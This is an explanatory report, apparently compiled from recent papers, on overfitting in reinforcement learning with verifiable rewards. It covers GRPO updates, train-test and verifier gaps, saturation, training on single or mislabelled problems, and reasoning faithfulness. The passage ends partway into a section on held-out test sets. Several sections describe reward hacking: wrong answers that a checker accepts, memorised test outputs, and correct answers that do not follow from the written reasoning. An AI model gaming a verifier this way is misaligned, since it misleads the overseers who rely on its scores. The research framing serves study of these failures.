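# Overfitting in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards: what it means and how to detect it

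## What does overfitting mean when a model is trained on checkable answers?

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a mathematics problem or writes code, the program accepts or rejects the attempt, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents a family of open language models, introduced the name but noted that earlier work had already rewarded models for correct answers and for code that ran properly. RLVR is now a standard stage in building models that reason through mathematics and programming problems.

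In machine learning generally, a model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training data and so does better on that data than on new data of the same kind. RLVR researchers use the word more loosely. Some mean that the training reward rises while accuracy on other problems doesn't improve. Others mean that the model has come to rely on a few ways of solving problems, that it produces wrong answers which the checker accepts, or that its reasoning has become worse on other kinds of task. A model can have any of these faults without the rest, so a measurement that detects one may miss the others.

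### One training step on one problem

A language model might be trained on the problem "What is 17 × 24?", with the stored answer 408. The model being trained is called the *policy*. In *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) define the state as the prompt plus the text the model has written so far, the action as the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy as the probability distribution over those choices. The probability of a complete response is the product of its token probabilities. The *base model* is the policy before RLVR began, whatever other training it had already had.

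The step begins with the policy sampling, say, eight complete responses to the problem, each called a *rollout*. Because sampling is random, the rollouts differ. One splits 24 into 20 and 4, adds 340 to 68 and gets 408; another makes a mistake in the addition and gets 398. A *verifier* then checks each rollout. Here it is an answer matcher, which extracts the final number and compares it with 408. The rollout earns a reward of 1 if the numbers match and 0 otherwise, regardless of its working. For code, the verifier would usually be a set of unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones.

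Suppose that two of the eight rollouts are right. A common way of turning these rewards into an update is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced for its DeepSeekMath model. GRPO compares each rollout with the others in its group and computes an *advantage*, which *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) writes out for rewards of 0 and 1:

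advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The group mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. These values depend somewhat on convention. As *OR Else* (2026) points out, implementations add a small constant to guard against division by zero, and the result varies with the group size and with the formula for the standard deviation. (Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the variance turns 1.73 into 1.62.)

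If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the step apart from any penalty term. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that dividing by the standard deviation gives more weight to problems on which the answers vary little in correctness. A single success among eight rollouts gets an advantage of 2.65, while each success in an even split gets 1.00. Without the division, these advantages would be 0.875 and 0.5.

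The last part of the training step updates the model's weights. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) gives the basic policy-gradient rule, which multiplies each rollout's reward, minus a baseline, by the direction in weight space that makes the rollout more probable, then averages over rollouts. GRPO replaces the reward minus the baseline with the advantage, which it applies equally to every token in the rollout, including mistakes the model later corrects. The update usually includes clipping, which removes the incentive to push a token's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value, and a penalty based on KL divergence (a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another), which discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference copy, typically the base model.

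In practice, each step covers a batch of problems, and the next step samples from the updated policy. An *epoch* is a full pass through the problems. In its exploratory experiments, *Tulu 3* ran roughly 13 epochs over the 7,473 training problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Such repetition is the usual reason to worry about overfitting.

### How far the supervised picture carries over

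In supervised learning, each training example pairs an input with a target text, and the loss measures how improbable that text is under the model. The usual sign of overfitting is a loss that keeps falling on the training examples while it rises on *held-out* examples, which are kept out of training. Some of this carries over to RLVR, where one can still hold problems out, and comparing results on them with results on the training problems is still informative.

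RLVR trains on prompts paired with automatic checks, without target texts to imitate. The training set in *Tulu 3* had 29,946 such prompts: the GSM8K problems, 7,500 problems from the MATH competition set, and 14,973 instructions with constraints that a function can test. Because the reward doesn't depend on resemblance to a reference solution, RLVR doesn't directly train the model to recite one. It can still teach the model the final answers to particular problems, as well as habits that happen to pass the check.

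The model also writes its own training text, and that text changes as the policy changes. The measured reward therefore depends on chance in both the choice of problems and the sampling of rollouts. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) separates these two sources of error. The extrinsic error is the difference between the policy's expected reward on the whole distribution of problems and its expected reward on the m training problems. The intrinsic error is the difference between the expected reward on the training problems and the average reward observed over n rollouts per problem. The paper's bound on the extrinsic error shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, and its bound on the intrinsic error shrinks in proportion to 1/√(mn). An experimenter with only m problems can still increase n, which makes the estimate of reward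 on those problems more precise but does not reduce the uncertainty about new problems.

Zhu and colleagues used this decomposition to prove lower bounds on reward for new problems. They compressed the weight changes drastically and obtained bounds within 6 to 11 percent of the trained models' measured accuracy in four domains, including mathematics and programming. This is good evidence that RLVR need not consist of memorizing the training set. But the main guarantee covers only the reward on problems from the same distribution as the training set, and it does not show whether a rewarded answer is right.

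Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* argues that supervised learning provides information roughly in proportion to the number of tokens, while a policy-gradient method receives a roughly constant amount per rollout, regardless of length. With a reward of 0 or 1, that amount is at most one bit, so the company's own run on MATH, with about 10,000 problems and 32 samples each, supplied at most about 320,000 bits. If a policy solves a problem one time in eight, the outcome of a rollout carries about 0.54 bits, and if it always solves the problem, the outcome carries none.

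A model trained on so little information could still memorize many answers. The run's 320,000 bits amount to 32 per problem, and picking out one answer from a thousand takes only ten. The count also doesn't predict how much the model's behavior will change. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning on language models continues to succeed even though the same kind of calculation implies it should be extremely inefficient.

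Overfitting appeared in reinforcement learning before the method was used to train language models. In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) trained agents on small grid mazes with a maximum reward of 2.1. On the simplest mazes, their convolutional agents averaged 2.1 in training whether they had 10 mazes or 10,000. On unseen mazes, agents trained on 10 averaged −0.1, while those trained on 10,000 averaged 2.1. When they assigned rewards at random, so that there was nothing general to learn, agents with 1,000 mazes still reached 2.0 in training. Adding randomness to the game, then a popular safeguard, neither prevented nor revealed the overfitting, and Zhang and colleagues recommended separate training and test sets. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, used separate training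 and test levels in CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels. With 100 training levels, one type of agent scored 99.45 in training and 66.79 on new levels. With 16,000, its training score fell to 89.24 but its score on new levels rose to 87.58. A follow-up, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019), reported that agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels looked competent on the early ones but had learned almost nothing about levels in general.

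### Four numbers and three gaps

Separate test sets settle the matter in CoinRun because the game itself decides whether the agent reached the coin, and because the test levels are the whole of what anyone wants from the agent. A language model trained with RLVR has a verifier that can be wrong and users who will ask for things the training set never contained. It takes four numbers to keep track of this:

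- A is the verifier's pass rate on the training problems.
- B is the verifier's pass rate on held-out problems from the same source.
- C is true correctness on those held-out problems.
- D is true correctness on the tasks that the model meets in use.

*True correctness* means that a response does what the task intended, whatever the verifier made of it. The distance from the first number to the last then splits into parts:

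A − D = (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − D)

Suppose, with invented figures, that A is 0.86, B is 0.74, C is 0.68 and D is 0.55. The total shortfall of 0.31 is then 0.12 (A to B) plus 0.06 (B to C) plus 0.13 (C to D). The split is this report's own way of accounting for the shortfall, not a published result. It is true by simple algebra and explains nothing by itself, but anyone who uses it has to say where the shortfall arose.

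A − B is the *train–test gap*, the part closest to the classical meaning of overfitting. B − C is the *verifier gap*. A wrong response that the verifier accepts is an *accepted error*, and the *hacked share* is the fraction of accepted responses that are accepted errors. Both terms follow *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026), whose analysis assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct response. In the invented example, the verifier gap is 0.06 and the pass rate is 0.74, so under that assumption about 8 percent of accepted responses are wrong. A real answer matcher may also reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, and these rejections offset accepted errors in the gap. Accepted errors on 9 percent of responses and wrongful rejections on 3 percent would also give a gap of 0.06, so a small verifier gap does not prove that the verifier is good.

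C − D is the *shift gap*. It arises when the tasks in use are *out-of-distribution*, meaning they differ in source or kind from the training problems. It can be negative if users' questions are easier than those in the test set.

Some of the four numbers take much more work to measure than others. A appears in the training log. B requires someone to set problems aside beforehand. C requires judging each response better than the verifier does, and D requires doing the same on tasks from actual use.

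The route from A to D is somewhat arbitrary. Suppose a model learns to print the exact outputs that pass one training problem's unit tests. Most people would call this exploiting the verifier, but it fails on held-out problems, so it raises only A and counts toward the train–test gap. The verifier gap includes only accepted errors that carry over to new problems.

### Gaps that exist before training

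Any of these gaps could have a cause other than RLVR. The held-out problems may be harder than the training problems. The base model may also have been trained earlier on one set of problems and not the other. The presence of test problems or their answers in that earlier data, called *contamination*, inflates B, while the presence of training problems makes A too high from the start. Thinking Machines chose Llama models over Qwen models for some of its experiments because Qwen's earlier training included data that improves mathematical performance, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning has added.

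Overfitting in RLVR is therefore best understood as how much a gap has changed from its value in the base model. The table adds figures for the base model, also invented, to the invented example.

| | A | B | C | D | A − B | B − C | C − D | A − D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| After RLVR | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
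| Change | +0.34 | +0.27 | +0.23 | +0.15 | +0.07 | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.19 |

Of the final shortfall of 0.31, then, 0.12 was there from the start and 0.19 came with training.

The train–test gap at a single point in training can be a misleading measure of overfitting. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters, on the MATH training problems for 20 epochs. Between epoch 5 and the end, success on the training problems rose from 68.69 to 77.06 percent, while accuracy on held-out problems stayed at around 72 percent. The model therefore went from doing about three points worse on the training problems than on the held-out ones to doing about five points better. The final gap alone would suggest five points of overfitting, but the gap had widened by eight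 points since epoch 5.

The same caution applies to inferring overfitting from a gap between training and validation rewards. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes an RLVR run on Dafny, a programming language with built-in proof checking, in which the average validation reward fell below the training reward. This pattern is consistent with overfitting, as the paper says, but it is equally consistent with a validation set that is harder than the training set. Comparing the same rewards before training can distinguish the two explanations.

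### Wasted and harmful training

All three gaps in the table widened, but the model still became more useful, since D rose from 0.40 to 0.55. A model can therefore overfit, in the sense of a widening gap, and still improve. Whether the overfitting matters depends on how D changes as A rises.

If A rises and D stays flat, the training is *wasted*. The later epochs of the run by Chen and colleagues look like this, with the caveat that they measured held-out accuracy and not performance in use. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, give a different sort of example. They compared ordinary GRPO with a variant that, every ten steps, discarded all but the single largest component of the accumulated change in each weight matrix. On a set of number puzzles, ordinary GRPO earned clearly higher training rewards and only marginally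 better test accuracy. Most of its additional reward evidently went into the train–test gap. (The variant is no remedy, since its safety scores dropped markedly.)

The *saturation step* is the first training step at which the training reward comes close to the highest level it reaches in the run. After that step, A has little room left to change, so it is little help in measuring the effects of further training.

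If A rises and D falls, the training is *harmful*. One way this can happen is that the verifier accepts more wrong answers. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the pass rate rises from 0.70 to 0.80 while the hacked share rises from 0.05 to 0.20. The fraction of responses that are both accepted and correct then drops from 0.665 to 0.64, even though the reward curve rises. Moya and colleagues prove that reward rises while correctness falls exactly when, at some point in training, the loss from a growing hacked share outweighs the gain from rising acceptance. They also produced this outcome in a language model.

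Training can also do harm through the shift gap, even when the verifier is perfectly sound. D is a single number only for a fixed mix of tasks. RLVR raised the smaller *Tulu 3* model's score on GSM8K from 84.3 to 87.6 but lowered its average on six safety tests from 87.2 to 85.5, while its average over all benchmarks rose from 64.4 to 64.8. Benchmarks are only stand-ins for use, but someone building a maths tutor and someone running a public help line would have grounds to disagree about whether that training helped.

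### What the four numbers leave out

All four numbers are forms of *pass@1*, the probability that a single sample solves a problem, averaged over problems. As Chen and colleagues write it, the chance of success on a given problem is the sum of the probabilities of all its correct responses, so policies that distribute probability differently among those responses can have the same success rate. For example, a policy that solves 17 × 24 by splitting the 24 in 40 percent of rollouts and by splitting the 17 in another 40 percent has the same success rate, 0.8, as a policy that splits the 24 in 80 percent of rollouts and never solves it any other way. The second policy has lower *entropy*, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible next tokens or answers, but A, B, C and D can be identical for the two.

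Averaging over problems can also hide losses on individual problems. Suppose the base model solves each of two problems half the time, and after training it always solves one and never the other. Pass@1 is 0.5 before and after. But given ten attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only one. This difference shows up in *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k samples solves a problem, averaged over problems. In the run by Chen and colleagues, training from epoch 5 to epoch 20 raised average pass@1 on two difficult benchmarks from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent.

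## Why does training reward keep rising after held-out accuracy stops?

In the 20-epoch run by Chen and colleagues, success on the training problems kept rising for fifteen epochs after held-out accuracy leveled off. This happened partly because most of the later training went into making the model more reliable on problems it could usually solve already. In each epoch, the model attempted about 7,500 problems eight times each. Problems it solved at least seven times carried 16.0 percent of the training weight early in the run and 64.3 percent later.

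### Practice on nearly solved problems

When a model solves a training problem seven times in eight, it can still gain the last eighth of the reward, and GRPO puts a lot of weight on the remaining failures. In a group of seven correct rollouts and one wrong one, the wrong rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and each correct one gets 0.38. Training reward rises whichever kind of mistake the update corrects, but the update helps on other problems only if the model makes the same mistake there, as it might if it sometimes drops a minus sign. If the model failed because it sometimes misreads one oddly worded question, the update helps only on that question.

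A problem drops out of GRPO's update once all eight rollouts are right, but it still affects the update in the plain policy-gradient method that Chen and colleagues use as a comparison. That method subtracts a moving average of past rewards, so the update makes all eight correct responses more probable.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Save Your Saturated Data*, tested how much a model can learn from such problems. They trained two small Qwen3 models for two epochs on 4,300 MATH problems that the starting model had solved in all eight attempts. With ordinary GRPO, the average over eight benchmarks rose from 28.15 to 28.93 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model and from 35.76 to 38.74 for the 4-billion one. When they replaced two of the eight rollouts with wrong solutions that the model had been asked to write, the averages reached 31.53 and 41.22. The solved problems were evidently still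 useful, as long as each group contained some wrong answers to compare with the right ones.

Another variant includes imaginary rollouts with zero reward when computing the group's mean and standard deviation, which gives every correct rollout the same positive advantage. The plain policy gradient treats a solved problem similarly. The smaller model ended at 29.15 with two imaginary rollouts and 30.70 with three, both better than ordinary GRPO. The larger model ended at 32.90 with two and 35.87 with three, both worse than ordinary GRPO, and 32.90 was also worse than no training. Reinforcing answers that are already right therefore does not reliably improve a model on other problems.

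The plateau in the 20-epoch run may also be less flat than "around 72 percent" suggests. Chen and colleagues report another run of the same length that gave right answers only 0.3 of their usual weight and used scoring that accepts a match in any boxed answer. Accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of the MATH test set, was 74.0 percent after 5 epochs, 75.6 after 10 and 76.5 after 20. On OlympiadBench, a harder set of competition problems, it rose from 36.3 to 38.5 percent between epochs 5 and 20. With one run per method, it's hard to say whether the lower weight, the looser scoring or chance produced these gains, but they show that held-out accuracy can keep rising after epoch 5 on this training set.

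Held-out accuracy may stop rising because the later learning is specific to the training problems. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) supports this explanation. It reports that a model's responses to problems from its RLVR training become more and more alike, while its responses to unseen problems stay varied. The difference is large enough to identify training problems from the responses alone, even after paraphrasing. *RLoop* (2025), which uses the term "RL overfitting", links the problem to forgetting, in which the policy loses abilities it had earlier in the run. If so, held-out accuracy could stay flat because gains on some problems offset losses on others. A third possibility is that the model has already gained most of what this kind of training can give it, whatever problems it practices on. Experiments that vary the number of training problems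 can help distinguish between these explanations.

### Training on a single problem

In an extreme case, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single algebra problem about the wind speed that puts a given pressure on a sail. The problem isn't hard. The base model usually reached the last step, taking the cube root of 2048, and answered 12.7 in 57.8 percent of samples. The stored answer was 12.8, which is slightly wrong. They filled each batch with 128 copies of the problem and sampled eight responses to each copy, making 1,024 attempts per step.

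Accuracy on the problem approached 100 percent before step 100. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by another 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. With a geometry problem instead of the algebra one, the benchmark average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000. Wang and colleagues call this continued improvement *post-saturation generalization*.

The model eventually overfitted its one training problem in some sense, but with no visible loss of performance on other problems. After about 1,400 steps, or roughly 1.4 million attempts at the training problem, it began to bury the correct calculation in unintelligible text in several languages. Its responses to test problems stayed readable, and it still scored 74 percent on MATH-500 at step 1,860.

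In a run on 1,209 problems, by contrast, training accuracy still hadn't saturated after 2,000 steps, but test accuracy showed no significant improvement after step 1,000. Training reward can therefore stop rising long before test accuracy does or keep rising long after, so you can't tell from the shape of the reward curve alone whether further training will help.

A model that already earns nearly all the reward can still learn from its occasional mistakes. If it solves the problem 99 percent of the time, about 8 percent of groups of eight rollouts will contain a mistake, so about ten out of 128 groups will have nonzero advantages at each step. But this remaining signal seems to account for only part of the improvement. Wang and colleagues also included a small entropy bonus in the training objective, which encourages varied output whether or not it is right. Without the bonus, accuracy improved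 little after step 150. Including it raised average accuracy by 2.3 points, and sampling the training rollouts at a higher temperature, which makes them more random, added another 0.8.

The gain on MATH-500, from 36.0 percent to about 74, needs more caution because the base model often failed to finish with an answer in the expected form. Wang and colleagues attribute a large part of the improvement to better formatting, both when training on some single problems and when training on the full set. Training on the algebra problem brought a clear gain beyond formatting, but a rising test curve in such a run still partly reflects the model learning to present answers.

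The best scores on MATH-500 were remarkably similar across training sets: 74.0 percent with the algebra problem, 74.4 with the geometry problem, 75.2 with the 1,209 problems and 75.4 with the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set. Wang and colleagues picked the best checkpoint by its test score, which flatters all four. Still, if a lack of fresh problems were what stopped held-out accuracy from rising, one would expect the run on 7,500 problems to end well ahead of the run on one. For this model, the limit seems to lie mostly elsewhere. (Not every problem works: one that the model almost never solved brought it to only 45.0 percent.)

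### How often can a model reuse its problems?

A fairer test of repetition keeps the length of training fixed. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, as part of a study of 63 training runs on mathematics problems. They varied how often problems were repeated while keeping the total number of presentations and the mix of difficulty the same. For example, 50,000 presentations could be 50,000 problems shown once, 2,000 shown 25 times or 500 shown 100 times. They found no significant loss of held-out accuracy when problems were shown up to 25 times, but clear overfitting at 100.

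In their setup, repetition therefore becomes harmful somewhere between 25 and 100 repeats. This threshold probably isn't constant, since the model in the single-problem run had seen its problem about 179,000 times by step 1,400 and still did well on the tests. With a fixed budget, more repeats also mean fewer distinct problems, so the worse result at 100 could come from the narrower selection as much as from the repetition. *Prompt replay* (2026) adds that the choice of which problems to repeat also matters. Its method reuses problems that the model solves about half the time, which give GRPO the most contrast between correct and incorrect answers. Accuracy rises faster at first, but aggressive reuse can make it plateau earlier, and training without replay eventually catches up.

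These results suggest that in the 20-epoch run by Chen and colleagues, repetition explains why training reward and held-out accuracy separated, but not why held-out accuracy stopped rising. Twenty repeats fall within the range that Tan and colleagues found harmless, so held-out accuracy might also have leveled off near 72 percent in a run of the same length on 150,000 different problems. Training reward would then have leveled off too, because it is itself a held-out measurement when the model has never trained on the problems before. This explanation remains a conjecture, because no one has run this exact comparison and the two studies used different models and problems.

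Part of the "something else" may be ordinary diminishing returns. Tan and colleagues measured the error rate L on 500 held-out problems, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5 family, and fitted

log L = −k(N) · log D + E(N)

where D is the amount of training data, N is the size of the model and E(N) sets the starting level. Each doubling of the data multiplies the error rate by the same factor, 2 to the power −k. Going from epoch 5 to epoch 20 is two doublings. With an invented k of 0.05, an error rate of 28 percent would fall only to about 26 percent over those fifteen epochs, and on a graph with an ordinary scale this would look much like a plateau. An experimenter with a few hundred test problems could easily mistake it for one.

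The coefficient k, which measures how efficiently a model learns, depends on size as

k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

Here K is the highest value that k can approach, and N₀ is the model size at which k reaches half of K. Larger models learn more per problem, but the advantage grows slowly beyond 32 billion parameters. The same formula fitted Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, explaining over 99 percent of the variance. The largest Llama peaked at about 50 percent accuracy, though, compared with about 59 percent for the largest Qwen. This is the broadest evidence on held-out curves in RLVR, and it shows steady improvement rather than an early stop. But Tan and colleagues describe efficiency as constant during the period of rapid improvement, so the good fit is weaker evidence about what happens late in a run.

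### Early saturation

Other models stop much sooner. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, argue that the time a model takes to saturate its training reward indicates whether it is learning or memorizing. They define the saturation step for a run of T updates as

t_sat = the earliest step t ≤ T − 50 at which r(t) ≥ 0.99 · r_max

where r(t) is the average training reward at step t and r_max is its highest value in the run. Excluding the last 50 steps avoids a spurious result when the reward is still climbing at the end. Because r_max is known only after the run, the formula can't tell an experimenter when to stop.

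For a benchmark M, the *pre-saturation gain* is the improvement from the start of training to the saturation step, M(t_sat) − M(0). The *post-saturation residual* is the best value of M from the saturation step onward, minus M(t_sat).

Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen and Llama models on just eight problems for 496 updates. For each model, they chose problems it could solve sometimes but not always. The table gives the results on one benchmark for each type of problem. SCP-Hard consists of science questions, and Quantum Lock is a graph puzzle. Gains are in percentage points.

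| Training problems and benchmark | Model | Saturation step | Pre-saturation gain | Post-saturation residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 1.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 0.9 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | −1.9 |
| Science, SCP-Hard | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 268 | 14.5 | 1.1 |
| | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 161 | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 61 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
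| Graphs, Quantum Lock | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 150 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29 | 10.1 | 7.1 |

The Llama models saturated first in every domain and mostly gained less. In mathematics and science, the residuals are small next to most of the gains, which seems to conflict with the long improvement after saturation in the single-problem runs. The conflict is partly a matter of scale, since those runs lasted up to 2,000 steps and had an entropy bonus, which Rahman and colleagues did not use. (The negative residual is odd. By the definition, the best value from the saturation step onward can't be lower than the value at that step, so the published figures must come from a slightly different calculation.)

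The link between slow saturation and large gains is weaker than it first appears. Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated well before Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B but gained more on MATH-500, by 32.1 points in the main table and 42.6 in a more detailed one. On Quantum Lock, Llama gained more than Qwen despite saturating at step 29, although on the other graph puzzle it gained only 1.8 points against Qwen's 19.8. Models that saturate later also have more time to accumulate gains. Llama-3.2-3B gained 0.20 points per update on MATH-500, against 0.10 for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but it stopped improving sooner.

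A small gain doesn't necessarily mean the model memorized its training problems, either. When Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama model on all 1,209 of their problems, it improved by only 2.4 points on MATH-500. The model had already gone through extensive instruction tuning, so it may have had less to gain from learning to format its answers.

### Learning wrong answers

The experiments with wrong labels give better evidence of memorization. Rahman and colleagues took 2,048 training problems and, for a fraction of them, replaced the stored answer with the model's most common wrong answer among 96 sampled responses to that problem. A model can then earn the full reward only by learning to give those wrong answers.

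With up to 30 percent of the answers replaced, test accuracy stayed close to its usual level in most settings. The Qwen models withstood up to 70 percent in mathematics and science. Llama in mathematics and science, and Qwen on graph puzzles, did worse from 50 percent upward. In mathematics, Llama's training reward followed nearly the same curve at every level of corruption, so it learned wrong answers about as easily as right ones. The result recalls the maze experiments by Zhang and colleagues, in which agents fitted rewards assigned at random. It is a less severe test, because every wrong answer was one that the model already tended to give. But it does show that a healthy reward curve can coexist with poor learning. (That Qwen improves even with mostly wrong labels raises a separate doubt about its test scores, related to the gains that some models make from random rewards.)

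In a smaller version of the same test, using the single-problem setup, a model that learned a wrong answer scored lower on MATH-500 than one that hardly ever earned a reward. Wang and colleagues first changed the stored answer to the algebra problem to 4, a wrong answer that the base model sometimes gave. The model learned it and reached only 57.0 percent on MATH-500. When they used 929725 instead, training accuracy never converged, and the model reached 64.4 percent.

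### Does the reasoning support the answer?

Rahman and colleagues found that in mathematics, Llama saturated early even though its responses to the eight training problems remained more diverse than Qwen's. Llama's responses were weaker in *reasoning faithfulness*, which here means that the written steps support the final answer. Llama more often gave a correct answer that didn't follow from its working.

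OpenAI's o3 model read each response and scored its faithfulness. A response scored 1 if its reasoning formed a coherent derivation of the stated answer, even a wrong answer. It scored 0.5 if the reasoning headed toward the answer but had major gaps, and 0 if the answer contradicted the reasoning or looked like a guess. Each measurement covered 128 responses, 16 for each of 8 problems. A high score means that the written reasoning coherently supports the answer, but it doesn't prove that the model being tested reached its answer that way.

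The check on this scoring was fairly limited. Two other models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemini 3 Flash, rated 16 of the same responses. Their agreement with o3, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect), was 0.752 and 0.649. But all 16 responses came from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, while the main finding concerns Llama's unfaithful responses, which a judge might score less reliably. A small check by hand found fair agreement.

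The diversity score has a problem of its own. GPT-4o sorted 16 responses to a problem into K groups by solution strategy. The score is then

diversity = (e^H − 1) / (K − 1)

where H is the Shannon entropy of the group sizes and e^H is the effective number of groups. Dividing by K − 1 turns this into a measure of how evenly the responses are spread over the strategies that appear, regardless of how many there are. Two strategies with eight responses each score 1. Nine strategies, one with eight responses and the others with one each, score only 0.58. So the result that diversity alone doesn't predict generalization may hold for this formula and fail for a simple count of strategies.

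Faithfulness alone separated the models only in mathematics. In science, nearly all models gave mostly faithful responses, and on graph puzzles Qwen and Llama were about equal. Rahman and colleagues found a consistent pattern across the three domains only when they combined the two measures by computing diversity over faithful responses. The model that generalized best then had the highest score in each domain. This result rests on a handful of models from two families, which differ in pretraining data, instruction tuning and many other ways. Any of these differences could produce both the unfaithful reasoning and the early saturation.

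Rahman and colleagues addressed this objection by training their own versions of Llama-3.2-3B, starting from the model before instruction tuning. They first trained one version on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and left the other without this step. They then fine-tuned each version on 43,500 problems, with either full reasoning traces or only final solutions. Finally, they ran RLVR under three difficult conditions: only eight training problems, 70 percent wrong answers, or a reward for agreeing with the majority of the model's own responses.

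Fine-tuning on the reasoning traces made the model's responses more faithful, delayed saturation and improved test results. Fine-tuning on solutions alone mostly failed, even after training on the extra mathematical text. The version trained on both the extra text and the traces did best under all three conditions. Training before RLVR can therefore prevent Llama's early saturation, which is not a fixed trait of the model family.

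It is less clear whether faithfulness is the cause. The traces also taught the model to write at length, try different approaches and check its work, and they contained about a billion tokens, against 0.27 billion for the solutions. A more direct test could fine-tune one copy of the model on sound traces and another on traces of the same length and style whose steps don't support the answer. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the reference model in these experiments, also did not improve on any test when trained on eight problems, although it had gained 10.8 points on MATH-500 in the earlier run. This difference is unexplained, but the later runs allowed responses four times as long, which may have mattered.

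### Removing part of the weight change

Ye and colleagues looked for overfitting in the weights themselves. If one part of the weight change improves reasoning in general and another part only raises the training reward, then removing the second part should lower the reward and leave test accuracy alone. Their procedure, *periodic rank-1 substitution*, works as follows:

1. Train with GRPO for ten steps.
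2. For each weight matrix, subtract the base model's weights from the current ones. The difference, ΔW, is the whole change since training began.
3. Split ΔW by singular value decomposition into a sum of simple matrices, ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, in order of size. Each term responds to a single direction in the layer's input and changes the output along a single direction.
4. Keep only the first term, enlarge it to the overall magnitude of ΔW, add it to the base model's weights and continue training from there.

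They applied this to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on Countdown, where the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target, and to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on GSM8K. On Countdown, training reward was clearly lower but test accuracy was nearly unchanged. Ye and colleagues take this as a sign of *implicit reward overfitting* in ordinary GRPO.

A simpler reading is that the procedure disrupts training. Every ten steps it discards most of the structure in the weight change and scales up the rest. The policy then has to recover, and the rewards it earns while recovering count toward the training curve. Any such disturbance should lower the curve, whether or not the discarded terms had anything to do with overfitting. The discarded terms were not just noise. When Ye and colleagues removed them once from a finished model, Qwen2.5-7B-R1, its score on an instruction-following test fell from 78.18 to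 74.64 and its score on a safety test fell from 77.41 to 73.22.

The training reward may have measured performance on questions the model had not yet trained on. Each update used 32 questions, so one pass through GSM8K takes about 234 updates. During the first pass, the model is scored on each question before it trains on that question, so a rise in reward can't come from memorizing it. If test accuracy didn't rise too, the gap would need another explanation, such as a difference in sampling or difficulty. Ye and colleagues do not separate rewards on new questions from rewards on repeated ones.

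A test on a finished model could help distinguish the two readings. One could remove the smaller terms once from an ordinary GRPO checkpoint and compare pass rates before and after on both training and held-out problems, using the same sampling settings. If the discarded terms mainly store what the model learned about particular training problems, the pass rate should fall much further on those problems than on held-out ones. If the substitution merely disrupts training, the two pass rates should fall by similar amounts, or hardly at all.

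## When does a held-out test set fail to show overfitting?

Comparing pass rates on training and held-out problems reveals overfitting only if the held-out problems are really new to the model. They may resemble the training problems so closely that what the model learns from the training set also helps on the held-out set. The model may also have seen them during pretraining. In either case, the held-out pass rate rises along with the training pass rate, and the gap between them can stay small no matter how specialized the model has become.

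### Training on the test set

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested for close resemblance by cheating on purpose. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues of the 20-epoch run.) They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another copy, the *oracle*, on its test problems, then scored both on the test problems. The *Oracle Performance Gap* (OPG) is the oracle's lead as a fraction of its own score:

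OPG = (oracle's score − standard model's score) / oracle's score

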